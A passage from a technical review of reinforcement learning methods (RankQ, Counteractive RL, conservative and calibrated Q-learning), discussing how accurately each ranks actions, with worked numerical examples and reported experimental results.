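The paper reports how often networks ranked successful actions above four types of alternative in a simulated cube-stacking task: random actions, very noisy actions, slightly noisy actions, and actions from other states. RankQ was the most accurate on all four. Conservative Q-learning and its calibrated variant did about as well on random and very noisy actions. They were less accurate on actions from other states and on slightly noisy actions, though on slightly noisy actions they eventually came close to RankQ.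 A network trained with only the ordinary loss was the least accurate and improved most slowly.

These accuracies come closer to testing how the network orders actions than anything reported for the other methods, but they use the labels that RankQ trains on. Those labels treat a slightly noisy action as worse even if it would have stacked the cube. The test also always includes the successful action, so it does not show whether the network ranked two inferior actions correctly. Rollouts that try different actions from the same saved simulator state could settle both points.

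RankQ improved performance greatly when data were scarce. With 200 recorded attempts at cube stacking, it raised the robot's success rate from 24% to 94%, while the best method without it reached 30%. Two modified versions of conservative Q-learning, one with the same smooth function and one that used only successful attempts, stayed near the starting level. Removing the comparisons with actions from other states eliminated most of the gain. The comparisons themselves therefore seem to matter, but we cannot tell from the success rate whether they helped by improving the order of inferior actions or just by identifying the best one.

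The closest thing to a disturbance test was transferring the trained policies from simulation to a real robot, with 72 trials for each policy. The starting policy succeeded in 31 trials, an early RankQ version in 64, and both the fully trained RankQ policy and calibrated Q-learning in 61. The three-trial difference is too small to favor either method. The fully trained RankQ policy had learned to save time by dropping the cube from a height, which worked in the simulator but made the real cube bounce.

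### Counteractive RL tries the lowest-ranked action

*Counteractive RL* (Korkmaz, 2026) changes the experience the agent collects, whereas the methods above change what the network learns from its experience. With probability κ, the agent takes its lowest-ranked action, aw, instead of a random one. Otherwise it takes the greedy action.

Early in training, the network's outputs are nearly random, so aw is probably no worse than any other action. Its estimate is unusually low, however, and the target does not depend much on which action the agent takes. Suppose the estimates average 0, aw's is the lowest at −0.3, and every target is about 0.5. A random action then gives an average error of 0.5, while aw gives an error of 0.8 and therefore a larger update. Korkmaz proves that the expected difference between the two errors is at least the average estimate minus the lowest, apart from two small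 terms that measure how far the network departs from these assumptions.

The argument weakens as the network learns. Once the network correctly values aw as a bad action, trying it lowers the reward and teaches the network little. The proof also does not show whether the larger updates make the ranking more accurate.

Korkmaz tested the method with Double DQN on 26 Atari games, with 100,000 steps of experience and five training runs. The median score was 9.3% of human performance, compared with 3.8% for ordinary random exploration and 4.6% for a method that adds noise to the network's weights. All three agents were still very weak players. Errors during training were up to 25% larger than with random exploration in the median game.

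With 18 actions and κ = 0.01, the change helps the agent learn the value of aw, because it tries aw about once in 100 visits to a state instead of once in 1,800. But the agent never deliberately tries the 16 actions ranked between the greedy action and aw.

In the earlier example with 18 actions, random exploration eventually corrects the underestimate of C. The counteractive rule would never try C, because C's estimate of 5 is above the estimates of 0 for the 15 worthless actions, and the agent would keep trying those instead. If C's estimate were −1, the agent would try it, but at a learning rate of 0.1 a single try would raise the estimate to 0.08, which is above 0, and the agent would stop trying it. The rule stops correcting an underestimate once the action no longer has the lowest estimate, much as greedy play stops correcting an overestimate once the action no longer has the highest.

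In a deep network, the ranking of actions changes so often that many actions probably rank last at some point. Korkmaz reports that, for this reason, the experiments needed no extra random actions. The study measured scores and the size of training errors, but it did not measure the accuracy of any action value or test the trained agents under disturbances. A natural next step would be to run Korkmaz's forced-action test on these agents, since an agent that has often tried aw might separate its value well from that of a2.

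### Conservative Q-learning lowers the values of untried actions

An agent that learns only from recorded data cannot try an overestimated action and discover the mistake. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) therefore makes the estimates pessimistic. It adds this term to the ordinary loss, with a weight λ:

$$\lambda\left(\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}[Q(s,a)]\right)$$

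The first average is over the actions that the current policy π would take, and the second is over the recorded actions. Training lowers the values of actions that are more common under the policy than in the data, and raises the values of those that are more common in the data.

For a single state with fixed targets, minimizing the total loss gives

$$Q(s,a)=\text{target}-\lambda\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{d(a)}-1\right)$$

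where d(a) is the action's share of the data. The correction depends on how common the action is in the data, not on how good it is. In the next table, the policy is still undecided and takes each of three actions a third of the time, and λ is 1.

| Action | True value | Share of the data | Conservative value | Calibrated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 60% | 10.4 | 10.4 |
| B | 9.8 | 2% | −5.9 | 7.0 |
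| C | 2 | 38% | 2.1 | 3.0 |

B is nearly as good as A, but the data rarely contain it, so the conservative method ranks it far below C. If A were unavailable for one step, the agent would choose C and lose 8, just as it would with network Y.

*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* proves, under mild conditions, that the values are too low on average over the actions the policy takes. This holds in the example, where the three conservative values average 2.2 and the true ones 7.3. But the values of A and C are slightly too high, so the guarantee does not hold for each action separately. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives the shortfall as a measure of how far the policy departs from the data. With λ = 1, this measure is the sum of (π(a) − d(a))²/d(a) over the actions, which is 5.0 here and would be zero if the policy copied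 the data exactly.

If an action never appears in the data, nothing in this calculation stops its value from falling. *RankQ* shows that, in a toy problem with a two-dimensional action, conservative Q-learning produced values several orders of magnitude larger than the other methods. Such values are hard to correct once the agent begins to explore.

Calibrated Q-learning stops lowering an action's value once it is below what a reference policy would earn from the same state. In the table, the reference is the average true value of the recorded actions, about 7.0. B's value stops there, which is still 2.8 too low but correctly ranks B between A and C. With a reference of 2, B's value would have stopped just below C's, so the ranking depends on how good the reference policy is.

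The data matter just as much for the conservative method. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* mixed expert and random data for two simulated robots, and the method's performance fell as the random share grew. This fits a method that favors recorded actions whether or not they were good, although a larger random share also leaves fewer expert examples.

The lower bound applies to averages, and the ranking accuracies in *RankQ* cover only comparisons with successful actions. Neither shows how accurately conservative or calibrated Q-learning values each alternative. Pessimism may still be sensible when a fault removes the greedy action, because a familiar action is less likely to turn out worse than expected than one the agent has never seen. But under pessimism a low value can mean either that an action is bad or that it is rare in the data, and a controller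 that uses the whole ranking must distinguish the two.
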